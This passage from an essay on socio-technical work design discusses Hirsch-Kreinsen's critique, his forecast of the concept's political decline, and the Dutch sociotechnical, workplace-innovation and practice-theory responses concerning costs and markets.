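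Hirsch-Kreinsen makes these points in an essay that draws partly on his own long involvement in the debate, and the two informants he quotes are anonymous. But the older history supports him, because the National Coal Board and the Ahmedabad mill owners had priorities other than spreading designs that worked. The charge of voluntarism is therefore most convincing as an explanation of why good designs fail to spread, but it does not show that they fail where companies try them.

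Advocates of the approach promise greater efficiency as well as better jobs. Because greater efficiency is an economic claim, they should explain to companies who pays for the redesign and when the money comes back. If they promised only better jobs, a defender could fairly reply that a method for designing work does not need a theory of markets.

### A forecast of political decline

Given these conditions, Hirsch-Kreinsen predicts that the debate on human-centred work will lose political weight, as will Industrie 4.0 and Industry 5.0. He points out that German innovation policy now concentrates on new technologies, especially AI and space technology, and that research funding treats work design as secondary. The European Commission tied Industry 5.0 to its strategic priorities, in particular the European Green Deal, which are losing political importance. He also sees a broader change of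 mood, in which people increasingly regard top-down decisions guided only by efficiency as the ideal.

Hirsch-Kreinsen calls the concept's prospects uncertain, but a decline may not be permanent. The concept has already recovered from one, and a new shortage of workers could again give employers a reason to offer better jobs. Works councils in German-speaking countries also have comparatively extensive legal rights over the design of jobs and work processes, which they can use even when the subject is out of fashion. Councils elsewhere in Europe often have weaker rights.

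### Replies from Dutch theory and practice theory

Some researchers, including Hirsch-Kreinsen, have tried to widen the socio-technical approach from within. *Sociotechnical perspectives on digitalisation and Industry 4.0*, which he published in 2019 with Ralf Kopp, Steven Dhondt and others, discusses modern sociotechnical thinking and the related theory of workplace innovation as European developments of the original approach. He and his co-authors found little research that applied the approach to digital industry.

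Modern sociotechnical theory comes from the Netherlands. Ulbo de Sitter, Friso den Hertog and Ben Dankbaar stated its aim in the title of a 1997 article as moving from complex organisations with simple jobs to simple organisations with complex jobs. Designers start with the structure of the whole organisation. They divide the flow of orders into separate streams, so that one team can do most of the work on a product or for a group of customers, and only then design individual jobs. In the metalworks, this could mean giving one team the drills, the coating line and all the brackets, which would leave far less for the planning software to coordinate. Oeij, Dhondt and Vaas (2025) also link the design of jobs to that of the organisation.

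This answers the complaint that socio-technical designers look only at the immediate work process. It also offers a way to handle organisation technology, because a company that simplifies its structure first can then buy software to fit it. It helps less with networks of firms, since no single company can redesign its customers and suppliers. It also makes the problem of costs worse, because reorganising a whole factory requires more money at the start than widening a few jobs, and it takes decisions away from more managers.

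The related theory of workplace innovation addresses the economic question more directly. In the volume by Kopp and Ittermann, Dhondt and colleagues apply it to the staffing problems of Dutch logistics companies. A company that cannot fill its vacancies has an immediate reason to improve its jobs, and the benefits may come soon enough to matter, but this reason exists only while applicants are scarce.

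At the 2018 conference, Hendrik Lager and Ralf Kopp used case studies to argue for a different approach, practice theory, which explains social life through what people routinely do. In this view, researchers should study how workers use a system day by day instead of inferring its use from the design. This answers the objection that the concept is static and separates technology too neatly from work. Hirsch-Kreinsen moved in the same direction in 2021 by adopting Wanda Orlikowski's idea that people in different settings turn the same technology into different working practices.

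Practice theory is much less useful on markets. Close observation can show that workers ignore the planning software whenever a rush order comes in, and perhaps that a particular customer is the cause, but it can't show how a small company could pay for a better arrangement. Neither the Dutch theory nor practice theory removes the gap between early costs and late benefits, the part of Hirsch-Kreinsen's criticism that matters most to companies. Public funding, longer-term credit or a shortage of workers could narrow that gap, but people who design jobs control none of these.
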